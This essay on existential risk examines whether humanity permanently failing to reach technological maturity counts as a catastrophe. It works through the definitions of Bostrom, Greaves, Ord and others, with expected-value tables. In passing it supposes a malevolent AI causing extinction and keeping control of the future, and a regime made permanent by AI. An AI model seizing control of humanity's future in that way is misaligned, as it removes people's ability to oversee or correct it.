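# Technological maturity and existential risk: does losing it count as a catastrophe, and on which values?

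## Technological maturity and existential catastrophe

An existential risk is a threat to the entire future of humanity. Extinction is the plainest case, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), also counts as an existential catastrophe any future in which humanity survives, perhaps for a very long time, but never reaches technological maturity, the state in which its technology is close to the limit of what is possible. Whether such a future should count depends partly on what advanced technology can do and partly on what makes a future good.

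Bostrom counts a risk as existential if it could bring about "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life", or if it could do drastic and lasting damage to that life's potential to develop in desirable ways. An existential catastrophe occurs when such a threat comes true. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and he counts a creature as intelligent if it can develop language, science, technology and a culture that accumulates. Descendants who had evolved or redesigned themselves until they no longer belonged to *Homo sapiens* would therefore still be humanity, and their arrival would not count as extinction. "Premature" means before technological maturity. If a civilization matures, realizes a reasonably large part of its potential and dies when the universe can no longer support it, Bostrom calls this an existential success.

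A civilization is technologically mature when its capabilities give it close to the maximum feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. That maximum is what humanity could reach given enough time and no catastrophe on the way. A mature civilization could presumably settle space on a large scale using self-replicating probes, which build copies of themselves wherever they land and send the copies on. It could also modify human biology and build computers powerful enough to emulate whole human brains or run entirely artificial sentient minds.

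A mature civilization need not do any of this. Bostrom adds in a note that the technologies only have to be available, meaning that the civilization could easily and quickly develop and deploy them if it chose to. A society of superintelligent machines that could rapidly invent the probes would count as mature before it had built one. Similarly, one farming society might be able to have starships within a few years but prefer to do without, while another that lives the same way lacks the knowledge and industry and can never acquire them. Only the first is mature, because maturity concerns what a civilization is able to do.

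### Four classes of catastrophe

Bostrom classifies existential catastrophes by when they occur relative to technological maturity. His category of human extinction covers every case in which humanity dies out before reaching it. A genetically engineered virus that spread for months before it began to kill might have this result. Bostrom includes even extinctions that would be fairly benign according to some theories of value. He also makes no exception for the possibility that another intelligent species might later evolve on Earth, because this is far from certain and the new species might lack the qualities that we have reason to value.

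In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Bostrom describes three forms of it. In unrecovered collapse, civilization permanently loses much of its technology. Something has to block recovery, and he suggests the permanent destruction of a critical resource, an irreversible degeneration of the human gene pool, or a discovery that lets tiny groups bring down civilization and can't be erased from human knowledge. In plateauing, progress levels off well short of maturity. A repressive world regime could hold it there, and ubiquitous surveillance and chemical manipulation of people's brains might make the regime impossible to overthrow. In recurrent collapse, civilization repeatedly falls and recovers until humanity goes extinct. For instance, the world might rebuild its industry after each nuclear war and then fight another.

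Bostrom doubts that plateaus or cycles could last very long. Humanity's technology would have to stay above the minimum for survival and below maturity throughout, and the longer the period, the more likely it is to leave that range, either by reaching maturity or by falling into a lasting collapse and perhaps extinction. He also counts it against cycles that we are living in the first one, which would be a little surprising if civilizations commonly went through many, with similar populations in each.

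A flawed realization is a future in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". It yields only a small part of the attainable value, and nobody can feasibly fix it afterwards. The technology may go to waste from the start, which Bostrom calls unconsummated realization. His example is a world where machines replace biological people but lack consciousness, so an immensely wealthy civilization contains no one to enjoy the wealth. An ephemeral realization starts well but is set up to decline. For example, humanity might split permanently into rival factions that use up their resources in a race to colonize space.

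In the last class, subsequent ruination, humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects but later loses them. The main danger may be a hostile encounter with outsiders such as extraterrestrials. Bostrom includes this class for completeness, since people today can affect what happens after maturity only by helping humanity reach it in a good state.

Bostrom points out that extinction and permanent stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, whereas flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a value judgment. Whether a future counts as stagnation depends only on its technology, not on whether its people are flourishing. Yet the general definition of existential catastrophe concerns the potential for *desirable* development, so a flourishing society without mature technology meets it only if that society has lost most of what was desirable. Bostrom thinks it has, and calls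 the permanent loss of maturity a "prima facie enormous loss" because mature capabilities could produce astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. But he also concedes that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition, and that one could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. Showing that a stagnant future would be a disaster therefore requires an argument about value, beyond classifying it as an existential catastrophe.

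### The classification of 2002

An earlier scheme, in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), used "posthumanity" rather than technological maturity as its main dividing line. Posthumanity is Bostrom's word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater intellectual and physical capacities and much longer lives. The paper divided the dangers into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is a relatively sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life goes on but humanity never develops into posthumanity. A shriek is a posthuman world that realizes only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable, and a whimper is a posthuman civilization that gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value. These categories match the 2013 classes fairly well, but the slow erosion of human values by evolutionary competition moved from whimpers to flawed realization.

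The larger change is that the 2013 definition concerns what a civilization can do rather than what its people become. A civilization with mature technology whose people permanently declined to enhance themselves might have counted as a crunch under the 2002 definition, but it would pass the 2013 test.

Bostrom's crunches include a collapsed society that cannot recover because its ancestors used up the easily reachable coal, oil and minerals. They also include a fundamentalist religious or ecological world government that permanently stops progress (he mentions Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*), and "technological arrest", in which the step to posthumanity proves too difficult. An intolerant world government that has posthuman technology but does little good with it counts as a shriek. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be neither, since humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom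 calls such horrors endurable, though he does not mean they are acceptable. He rated a crunch much less probable than a bang. He also recognized that his wording made a failure to develop technological civilization an existential disaster by definition.

Bostrom was more cautious on one point in the earlier paper. He acknowledged an implicit assumption that being alive is no worse than not existing, and allowed that if this were false, deliberately ending the human race would not be an existential disaster. By 2013, he counted premature extinction as an existential disaster in every case.

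### Value and expected value

Something has final value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), helping people is good because it satisfies their needs, and satisfying their needs is good because it brings them pleasure, but the chain must eventually end in something that is good for its own sake. The means add no value of their own, so no value would be lost if someone reached the same end by a shorter route. In another of the article's examples, which is closer to the case of technological maturity, lending one's home for a year to a struggling artist may be good because of the masterpieces he could create there, even if he squanders the opportunity. Capabilities that a civilization has but may never use seem to be good in this derivative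 way. Bostrom's case for maturity is instrumental, so it holds only if no lesser technology would secure most of the same good.

Expected value is the average of the values of the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the case of a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. Taking an umbrella is worth 5 to her whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, which gives

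0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4,

so she does better to take it. Now let the umbrella be worth 4, a soaking 2 and a dry walk with free hands 8. The order of the outcomes is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4, and the advice is reversed. The sizes of the gaps matter as well as the ranking. Someone who wants to show that missing maturity is a catastrophe has to show more, then, than that a mature civilization would be better than a less advanced one. The question is how much better.

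One influential answer comes from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. On the total view, as the EA Forum's *Total view* defines it, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total wellbeing, whether because people are better off or because there are more well-off people. Bostrom made similar simplifying assumptions in 2013, namely that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord note that the continuation and expansion of humanity are extremely important on the total view but matter relatively little on the average view, which ranks outcomes by wellbeing per person.

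The total view implies that a large enough gain in the number of lives can make up for any loss in their quality. On this view, for any world of very well-off people, there is a better world with far more people, whose lives are all barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who raised this well-known problem, called it the Repugnant Conclusion.

### Five possible futures

Five imagined futures make it possible to compare these ideas case by case.

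| Future | What happens | Mature technology? | Bostrom's class (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early extinction | Every human being dies this century. No machines, descendants or later species carry on. | No | Human extinction |
| Prosperous plateau | One billion people live well on Earth for a billion years. | No | Permanent stagnation (plateauing) |
| Subsistence collapse | Industrial civilization falls. A few million survivors farm and forage, and nobody ever rebuilds it. | No | Permanent stagnation (unrecovered collapse) |
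| Permanent dictatorship | A regime with mature technology makes itself impossible to remove and decides how everyone else may live. | Yes | Flawed realization |
| Mature civilization | Humanity settles space and lives well until physical limits end its history. | Yes | None |

The numbers in the prosperous plateau come from Bostrom, who uses them to estimate how many potential lives would be lost in an existential catastrophe. He follows Parfit in supposing that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and assumes that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably. This gives 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, his most conservative estimate of the loss. On the plateau, humanity gets that future and nothing beyond it. Given his doubts about long plateaus, Bostrom would presumably think this very unlikely, and he may well be right. The case is still useful because it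 has many good lives and lacks only maturity, so how we judge it depends on how much maturity matters.

A repressive regime can fall on either side of Bostrom's line, depending on whether it halts technological progress or reaches technological maturity. The dictatorship considered here has reached maturity. It rules as many people as live on the plateau, for as long, and keeps them healthy and fed on Earth. The main differences from the plateau are that its subjects are not free and that its rulers could do far more with their technology but don't. Classifying this outcome as a flawed realization requires a value judgment, whereas classifying the plateau does not. The plateau is in the same class as the subsistence collapse, even though almost anyone would rather be born into the plateau.

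According to *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, most ethical and empirical views would make preventing extinction a priority, whereas the priority of preventing other existential catastrophes depends much more on what one considers desirable development. Not everyone agrees about extinction, though. Bostrom cites the philosopher James Lenman, who has argued that it largely doesn't matter when humankind dies out, as long as it doesn't happen too soon. Which of the other four futures are existential catastrophes compared with the mature civilization, and on what values?

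## Choosing a definition of existential catastrophe

Bostrom defines permanent stagnation by technology alone, so the prosperous plateau counts as permanent stagnation whether or not it is a great loss. Under some other definitions of existential catastrophe, we can't classify the plateau until we have judged how much it is worth.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes how a descriptive definition can arise from an evaluative idea, such as losing most of the value of the future. We replace the evaluative words with descriptive ones that we believe pick out the important cases. The replacement depends on our beliefs about what is valuable and how the world works, so someone with different beliefs may think the two definitions cover quite different events. "Never reaches technological maturity" looks like such a replacement. For Bostrom, it picks out enormous losses.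 Someone who thinks a billion good years are about as much as we could want from history might agree that a civilization that plateaus for that long has stagnated, but deny that anything terrible has happened.

Bostrom also characterizes existential risks by their scope and severity. They affect all or almost all future generations, and they are at least "crushing", meaning that they cause death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. The subsistence collapse fits this description. The plateau fits only if we compare its people with the people who could have lived in a mature civilization, because life on the plateau needn't be worse than life is now.

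### Extinction as a definition and as a benchmark

Greaves considers definitions based on extinction, loss of actual value, loss of expected value and loss of potential. She thinks the best version of the extinction definition is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

Whether the plateau meets this definition depends on what counts as premature. Its people presumably die out when Earth becomes uninhabitable, although a civilization in space could last much longer. If extinction is premature whenever it comes earlier than physics requires, the plateau ends in an existential catastrophe after a billion good years. But this seems to date the catastrophe too late. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that nobody can escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture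 for decades and everyone dies. The eruption is bad, but most of the damage was done when the regime became permanent, because something was bound to end humanity after that. Similarly, anyone who thinks the plateau is a catastrophe should date it to when humanity lost its chance of maturity.

Greaves rejects the extinction definition because it leaves out futures that seem similarly bad. These include a permanent fall to subsistence, a lasting totalitarian regime, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people Earth can support. For her other definitions, she uses extinction as a benchmark and counts any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, as an existential catastrophe.

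The benchmark works only if premature extinction is enormously bad, and Greaves acknowledges that not everyone thinks so. Some people give much more weight to reducing suffering than to increasing happiness. Others think that humans harm animals so much that the world would be better without us. They may still want to call a permanent totalitarian takeover an existential catastrophe, but they would need a different benchmark. For people worried about animals, Greaves suggests using only the intrinsic value of the human lives that extinction would prevent.

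### Actual value and expected value

One could define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by how much would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This excludes the happiness of aliens we never meet, since they would be just as happy without us.

If we define existential catastrophe by actual value, we can never be sure in advance which events are existential catastrophes. If humanity settles on a plateau that looks permanent but leaves it after ten thousand years and reaches maturity, then settling there was not an existential catastrophe. The definition also covers some ordinary events. Helping someone across the road may change who meets whom, and therefore which people are later born, one of whom may found a permanent dictatorship. Greaves thinks it is arguably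 a little strange to call the help an existential catastrophe. She doesn't think this refutes the definition, because refusing to help could just as easily have had the same result, so nobody has a reason to stop helping people across roads. Counting only the harm that is part of the event itself would avoid the oddity, but it would also exclude extinction, since most of the harm from extinction lies in the future.

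Expected value avoids these difficulties because it depends on what is likely rather than on what eventually happens. Let p stand for the probabilities that our evidence supports, and E[V, p] for the expected value of the world given those probabilities. Let p_C be the probabilities once we suppose that some event C happens, and p_X the probabilities once we suppose that humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. For Greaves, C is an existential catastrophe if

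E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X]).

The left side is the expected value that we lose if C happens. The bracket on the right is what we would lose through painless extinction, and α, the loss threshold, is the share of that amount we must lose for the event to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She doesn't mind that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, because the concept itself is vague in the same way. The benchmark matters because if extinction would make the world better, the bracket is negative, and even an event that changed nothing would count as an existential catastrophe.

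Suppose the only possible futures are extinction, worth 0, a permanent plateau, worth 10, and a mature civilization, worth 100. How much we lose by settling on the plateau then depends on how likely each future was before.

| Chance of extinction | Chance of the plateau | Chance of maturity | Expected value now | Effect of settling on the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 51 | Loses 41, or 80% |
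| 50% | 40% | 10% | 14 | Loses 4, or 29% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.9 | Gains 8.1 |

The plateau is a tenth as good as the mature civilization in every row. With good prospects, settling for it is an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50% but not at 90%. With middling prospects, it is a serious loss but not an existential catastrophe at either threshold. When extinction is very likely, a guaranteed plateau is much better than we could otherwise expect. Bostrom classifies the plateau the same way in all three cases.

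These results also depend on maturity being only ten times as good as the plateau. If maturity were a million times as good, losing even a 1% chance of it would remove more than 99.9% of the expected value, and the plateau would be an existential catastrophe in every row. Someone who assumes that maturity has astronomical value may therefore have to count the plateau as an existential catastrophe even if they are quite pessimistic about reaching maturity.

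### Finding out, and being permanent

Supposing that an event happens is different from learning that it has happened. In one of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship takes over the world and a resistance movement forms. People reasonably hope to overthrow the regime, but powerful AI technology has made it permanent, and only its inner circle knows this. If everyone else finds out, their expectations for the future will collapse. It still seems natural, though, to call the takeover the catastrophe, rather than the discovery that it was permanent.

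Conditioning, the usual way to update probabilities on new information, would wrongly count finding evidence of a lock-in as an existential catastrophe, because the discovery makes a bleak future look much more likely. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, in which we work out what would be likely if an event happened and hold fixed whatever the event would not cause. Finding evidence of a lock-in doesn't cause one, so the discovery is not an existential catastrophe. Similarly, a proof that nobody could ever leave the plateau would be terrible news but not the catastrophe itself.

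Past catastrophes raise a further puzzle. Suppose people have known for a thousand years that humanity is stuck on a plateau. Their probabilities already reflect this, so supposing that humanity became stuck doesn't change them, and it seems to follow that no catastrophe occurred. Greaves replies that we can use the evidence people had before humanity became stuck. Another solution is to use objective chances, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord do, since these could have fallen when humanity became stuck, whatever anyone knew. But we would then have to say which chances count. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the chance of the actual future was always 1, so Greaves instead considers the chances that appear in ordinary descriptions of people and politics. She finds this unhelpfully complicated and leans toward using evidence.

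Greaves also requires the loss to be permanent. Otherwise, a sadist who created an astronomical number of people this century and tortured them all could cause an existential catastrophe even if everything returned to normal by 2200. That would be horrific, but the cases that worry people are those that make the whole future worse.

Grilo (2024), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a commentary on Greaves's paper, argues that human extinction would usually not be permanent in the required sense, because another intelligent and sentient species would probably evolve. He assumes that this would take 132 million years on average after an impact like the one 66 million years ago, and that Earth has another billion years available. The chance that no such species evolves in time is then e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%. This very confident conclusion rests on a single case, since the 132 million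 years is simply double the time since that impact. Grilo makes an exception for extinction caused by a malevolent AI, which would probably keep control of the future. The early extinction considered here avoids the issue because no later species carries on.

Permanence is also a matter of degree. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, a post, objects to a sharp line between recoverable and unrecoverable states. The post argues that two disasters from which we might recover can leave very different chances of extinction, so we still have to estimate expected values to decide which to work on. This seems right, and it also applies to plateaus. A plateau that humanity has a 30% chance of leaving is a much smaller loss than one it has a 1% chance of leaving, although neither is strictly permanent.

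### What potential means

Bostrom and Ord both define existential catastrophe in terms of potential rather than expected value. Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Convergence Analysis's *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes a passage from his book that comes close to describing the plateau. Ord argues that if our potential greatly exceeds the current state of civilization, then anything that locks in the current state, such as irrevocably relinquishing further technological progress, is an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer immediately, but the long-term result may be catastrophic.

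The argument depends on its first clause. Anyone who doubts that our potential greatly exceeds a billion years of good lives can accept the whole passage and still deny that the plateau is a catastrophe. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a civilization locked into a terrible form "with little or no value". The plateau, with its 10¹⁶ good lives, has little value only in comparison with something much larger.

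Ord leaves his threshold vague, but he says that very little of our potential remains after an existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis would make this explicit by requiring the loss of "the vast majority" of that potential. A permanent loss of 60%, for example, would probably be what its post calls a non-existential trajectory change, which can still be very important.

Potential might be defined as the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves points out that hardly anything would then destroy it, since even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together atom by atom. She also gives a more realistic counterexample, "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is around a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. The best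 possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, so this definition implies that no potential has been lost. Yet the takeover still seems to be an existential catastrophe, even with a slim chance of escape.

Using the numbers from the table, suppose that overthrowing the regime leads to a mature civilization worth 100 and that otherwise the future is worth nothing. The best possible future is still worth 100, but the expected value is only 1. If the expected value was 51 before the takeover, it has fallen by 98%. If the chance of escape later disappears, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call this a second existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value is lost. The second loss is far smaller than the first in absolute terms. An event can therefore be as bad as extinction would be at that time but far less bad than extinction would be today.

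Potential might instead mean the value we could expect if humanity always did the best thing available to it. Greaves objects that this definition excludes many of the cases we worry about, such as a permanent dictatorship, which is a catastrophe because we don't expect people to do the best thing. The definition would also classify plateaus oddly. If a world government forbade progress, humanity would keep its potential, because a perfectly wise humanity would lift the ban whenever that was best, but if the necessary minerals had run out, the potential would be gone, even though people lived in exactly the same way. Greaves concludes that potential can only be satisfactorily understood as expected value, and that talking about expected value directly would be less confusing.

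### Never settling space

Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the opposite of an existential catastrophe an "existential eucatastrophe", an event after which there is much more expected value than before. "Eucatastrophe" is J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. The origin of life may have been an existential eucatastrophe. Escaping from the dictatorship with the narrow escape hatch would be another, and so would settling on the plateau in the last row of the table, because in that case it saves humanity from almost certain extinction.

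Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom compares our future with the best we could achieve, so under his definition, failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. They find it more natural to think about events than non-events. If life never arises on a planet where it could have, it would be odd to call this a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

Greaves applies the same idea to space. Establishing the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event that might be an existential eucatastrophe. Never establishing one is not an event, so a person could reasonably deny that it is an existential catastrophe. She adds that something that made settlement much less likely could still be an existential catastrophe. For example, an agreement by every government to ban space travel irreversibly would be an event, but if people kept choosing other priorities over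 settlement until it was too late, there might be no event.

These two histories could contain the same people living the same lives, so the difference can't be in how good they are. Greaves says this understanding of events is natural but not obligatory. Convergence Analysis prefers to let the term cover futures in which nothing looks like a catastrophe at the time, and Ord dates slow disasters from the point of no return. We could treat a gradual slide onto the plateau the same way if there was a time after which humanity could no longer leave. But if people could always have left and never did, they may have been technologically mature by Bostrom's standard all along, provided they could have developed the technology quickly and easily.

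### Separating extinction from stagnation

A simpler response to these complications is to use separate terms. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise people to say "extinction risks" when they mean extinction risks. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) does so in *Extinction of the human species*, and keeps Bostrom's definition for the broader category of existential risk.

A contributor to the EA Forum goes further and proposes discussing extinction risks separately from "stagnation risks", meaning all other existential risks. The contributor worries that many people who would readily agree to prevent extinction don't share the goal of creating as many happy minds as possible, and may lose interest if the two goals are presented together. In a later addition, the contributor divides existential risks into extinction, collapse, flawed realization and plateauing, and suggests that many more moral theories give us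 reason to prevent the first two than the last two.

This division usefully separates the plateau from the subsistence collapse, two outcomes that Bostrom puts in the same class. It is less convincing about flawed realization, which includes the permanent dictatorship. Greaves expects that even people who don't think extinction would be enormously bad would count a totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. So the number of moral theories that condemn a future doesn't depend only on which of these groups it is in.

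Giving each future a separate name also doesn't settle how bad it is or what we should do about it. Suppose someone claims that a risk is existential because it threatens happiness, freedom, knowledge or some other value. Whether the outcome fits the category depends on the definition. Whether the loss is comparable to that of extinction is a separate question. The loss from a plateau might be much smaller, even if a mature civilization would be much better than the plateau. Whether preventing the outcome should take priority over ordinary goods, such as curing diseases or ending poverty, depends not only on the size of the loss but also on how likely it is, how much we can do about it and what we would have to give up.

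We can ask all of these questions without assuming that only wellbeing matters. Most of Greaves's examples involve a huge loss of total welfare, but she says in a note that a sufficiently large loss of non-welfare value could in principle count too. Someone who appeals to freedom or knowledge would then have to show that losing that value is comparable to losing humanity's whole future, which is harder than showing that it matters.

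## From technological capability to astronomical value

The case for counting the plateau as a catastrophe depends on what a mature civilization could do that people on the plateau could not. Bostrom doesn't number his premises, but his argument is roughly as follows.

1. Mature technology would use matter, energy, space and time much more efficiently than less advanced technology can.
2. It would also put far more of these resources within reach, because a mature civilization could settle space.
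3. A civilization can turn such resources into things of value, such as long and happy lives.
4. The more of these things there are, the better the future is.
5. A mature civilization would use its resources well enough to create much of this value.
6. So if humanity permanently loses its chance of maturity, it loses most of the value it could have attained.

The premises about efficiency and reach are empirical, and they could be false if, for example, nobody can build a ship that survives the journey between stars. Premise 4 is evaluative, and no discovery in physics could establish it. The other two are mixed. The premise about conscious minds run on computers depends partly on facts about minds and computers, and partly on whether a year of happiness in a computer is worth as much as a year of ours. Premise 5 predicts what a civilization will do, but it also needs a standard for what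 counts as using resources well. Bostrom says only that mature capabilities "could be used" to produce outcomes of great value, which is weaker than saying that they would be.

He supports premise 3 with some economics. How much an economy can produce normally depends on its technology and its supplies of labour, land and machinery. He suggests that with mature technology, most of these become interchangeable, and the ultimate limit on production is the energy available to do useful work. A newly mature civilization would have only one planet and perhaps some of its surroundings. Since nothing travels faster than light, it would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually obtain. Nearly all the value would therefore come late, and a civilization might do best to save its energy until the universe is colder, when some computations would use less of it. Even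 a delay of several million years is brief compared with these billions of years.

Premise 4 may not need to assume that creating extra people is good. Bostrom argues that resources would matter even on a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by how they affect particular people. Minds running on computers, or people whose bodies technology could keep repairing, might live indefinitely, and how much life they got would depend on the resources they controlled. This gives people who live to see technological maturity a reason to care about what follows, but not people who die before then.

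### The size of the future

Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people would say the greater difference is between peace and the war that leaves survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because killing everyone would also end human history. Civilization began a few thousand years ago, and Earth may remain habitable for another billion years. If that possible history were a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

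Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ lives on Earth amounts to 10¹⁸ years of life. His next estimate includes life on other planets. He uses the density of ordinary matter to estimate roughly how many stars are in the part of the expanding universe that we could ever reach, and assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. This gives about 10³⁴ years of biological human life. At 10¹⁸ years per planet, that implies 10¹⁶ habitable planets and about 10¹⁹ stars. He admits that several of the inputs are debatable, but the total would still be astronomical if it were off by a few orders of magnitude. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, puts the number of accessible star systems at roughly 10²², which would make the total about a thousand times larger.

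Bostrom's largest estimate assumes that most future minds will be emulations of human brains. The futurist Robert Bradbury estimated that one star could power 10⁴² operations per second with efficient computers built by advanced nanotechnology. If a human brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, a star could run 10²⁵ minds at once. Over an average stellar lifetime of 5 billion years, they would live a combined 5 × 10³⁴ years. For 10¹⁹ stars, the total is 5 × 10⁵³ years of life, close to Bostrom's reported lower bound of 10⁵⁴.

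On these assumptions, a single star powering emulations would support about five times as many years of life as biological people could live on all the habitable planets within reach. A civilization might therefore create astronomical value without settling other stars, provided that emulations are conscious and their lives are as good as ours. If either condition fails, the efficiency of emulation adds much less value, and the argument depends mostly on space settlement.

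### What the plateau would lose

Parfit's argument doesn't depend on starships or emulations, because extinction this century would prevent 10¹⁶ lives on Earth alone. But a civilization that survived at a technological plateau would still have the full history on Earth that Parfit imagined, including all of those lives.

From the Earth figure alone, Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. This argument applies to extinction but not to the plateau, where all of these lives would still be lived. He adds that life on Earth could become considerably better through technological and moral progress, so lives on the plateau might be worse than they could have been. But this would amount to losing 90% of the value only if progress would have made lives ten times as good as those of people who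 already live well.

We can compare the futures by counting only years of life. In the table, we assume that a population of five million survives the subsistence collapse and lasts for a billion years.

| Future | Years of life | Share of 10¹⁸ (Earth) | Share of 10³⁴ (biological life in space) | Share of 10⁵⁴ (emulations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early extinction | About 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Subsistence collapse | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 0.5% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 5 × 10⁻³⁹ |
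| Prosperous plateau | 10¹⁸ | 100% | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻³⁶ |
| Permanent dictatorship | 10¹⁸ | 100% | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻³⁶ |

On the Earth figure, the subsistence collapse loses more than 99% of the possible years of life, even before we consider how hard those lives would be. So this form of permanent stagnation is nearly as bad as extinction on quite modest assumptions, while the plateau loses nothing. The plateau counts as a catastrophe only if we use the cosmic figures, and on those all four futures look almost equally worthless. If value is linear and the dictatorship's subjects have lives worth living, the difference between living under the dictatorship and living well on the plateau is at most about one part in 10¹⁶ of what humanity could have had.

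Expected values make the contrast sharper. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill supposes that humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving until Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, with at least ten billion lives per century. This gives at least 10¹⁴ expected lives, enough to argue that extinction would be terrible. But a guaranteed plateau would have 10¹⁶ lives, a hundred times as many, so someone who relied on the Earth-bound estimate alone should regard settling on the plateau as a eucatastrophe. The *Summary* adds that any non-negligible chance of spreading into space or creating digital sentience makes the expected number larger still. That chance strengthens the case against extinction, but the case against the plateau depends on it.

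The cosmic figures also give us reason to doubt that maturity is the right threshold. The estimate of 10³⁴ requires interstellar travel and a great many habitable planets, but it doesn't require emulations or an economy close to the maximum feasible. A civilization could spread across all those planets and never learn to run minds on computers. If emulations are possible, that civilization never reaches maturity, so it belongs in the class of permanent stagnation, even though it is 10¹⁶ times as good as the plateau. Compared with 10⁵⁴ years of emulated life, however, it achieves only one part in 10²⁰ of the value. The instrumental argument supports whichever technologies would secure most of the value, and whether these amount to full maturity depends on which estimate we believe.

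### A very small chance of a very large future

Suppose humanity will either stay on the plateau or reach a mature future containing 10³⁴ years of life. Let the plateau be worth 1, so that the mature future is worth 10¹⁶, and let q be the chance of reaching it. With linear value, the expected value is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × 10¹⁶ ≈ 1 + q × 10¹⁶.

If something now forecloses maturity, we keep the 1 and lose the rest. For this to be a loss of 90%, Greaves's suggested threshold, the part we lose must be nine times the part we keep. That requires

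q ≈ 9/10¹⁶,

or roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads fifty times in a row. At a threshold of 50%, one chance in 10¹⁶ is enough. If the mature future would contain 10⁵⁴ years of life, a chance of 9 in 10³⁶ makes foreclosing it a 90% loss. Adding a risk of extinction barely changes this. Even if humanity would otherwise almost certainly die out at once, a guaranteed plateau would be a 90% loss as long as the chance of the 10³⁴ future was above 10 in 10¹⁶.

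I find it hard to accept that such a chance could settle the matter.

People were almost certain to spend a billion years on the plateau before the chance disappeared, and its loss made that certain. Their future is almost certainly the same as it would have been, yet the loss counts as 90% as bad as extinction, which would have taken the billion years away.

Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to maximize expected value even when a tiny probability of an astronomical payoff decides the result. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that extremely small chances are an unresolved problem for theories that add up value in this way. Greaves's definition doesn't require fanaticism. She uses expected value because it is orthodox, and says that anyone who favours another decision theory can substitute its way of valuing uncertain prospects. Someone who ignored all chances below one in a trillion would conclude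 that foreclosing maturity in this example loses nothing.

But the chance may be much larger than that. Bostrom points out that when an analysis gives a disaster an extremely low probability, the probability that the analysis contains a hidden error may be much higher. The same applies to good outcomes. Nobody knows enough about future technology to trust a calculation that puts the chance of settling space below 9 in 10¹⁶.

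*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) considers futures confined to Earth, the Solar System or the Milky Way, others limited only by known physics, and the possibility of digital people. It estimates about 10³⁰ expected lives, or about 10²⁸ for someone extremely pessimistic about the more expansive scenarios. The plateau has a trillionth of the lower figure. These estimates don't fully remove the worry about small chances, because a large expected number may itself come from a small chance of a much larger number. For instance, a one-in-a-million chance of 10³⁴ lives is enough to give 10²⁸ expected lives.

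Someone who gives space settlement a 10% chance can call the plateau a catastrophe without relying on tiny probabilities, but linear value still leads to uncomfortable choices. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people, and appeals to the intuition that we should not give up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of a better future, however good, and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. With linear value, we should take the gamble whenever the better future is more than a thousand times as good. A 0.1% chance of 10³⁴ years of life would be worth 10¹³ times as much as the plateau. Anyone who would still refuse the gamble has a reason to doubt that value keeps growing in proportion to resources, even if they are optimistic about space.

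### Whether the resources would be put to good use

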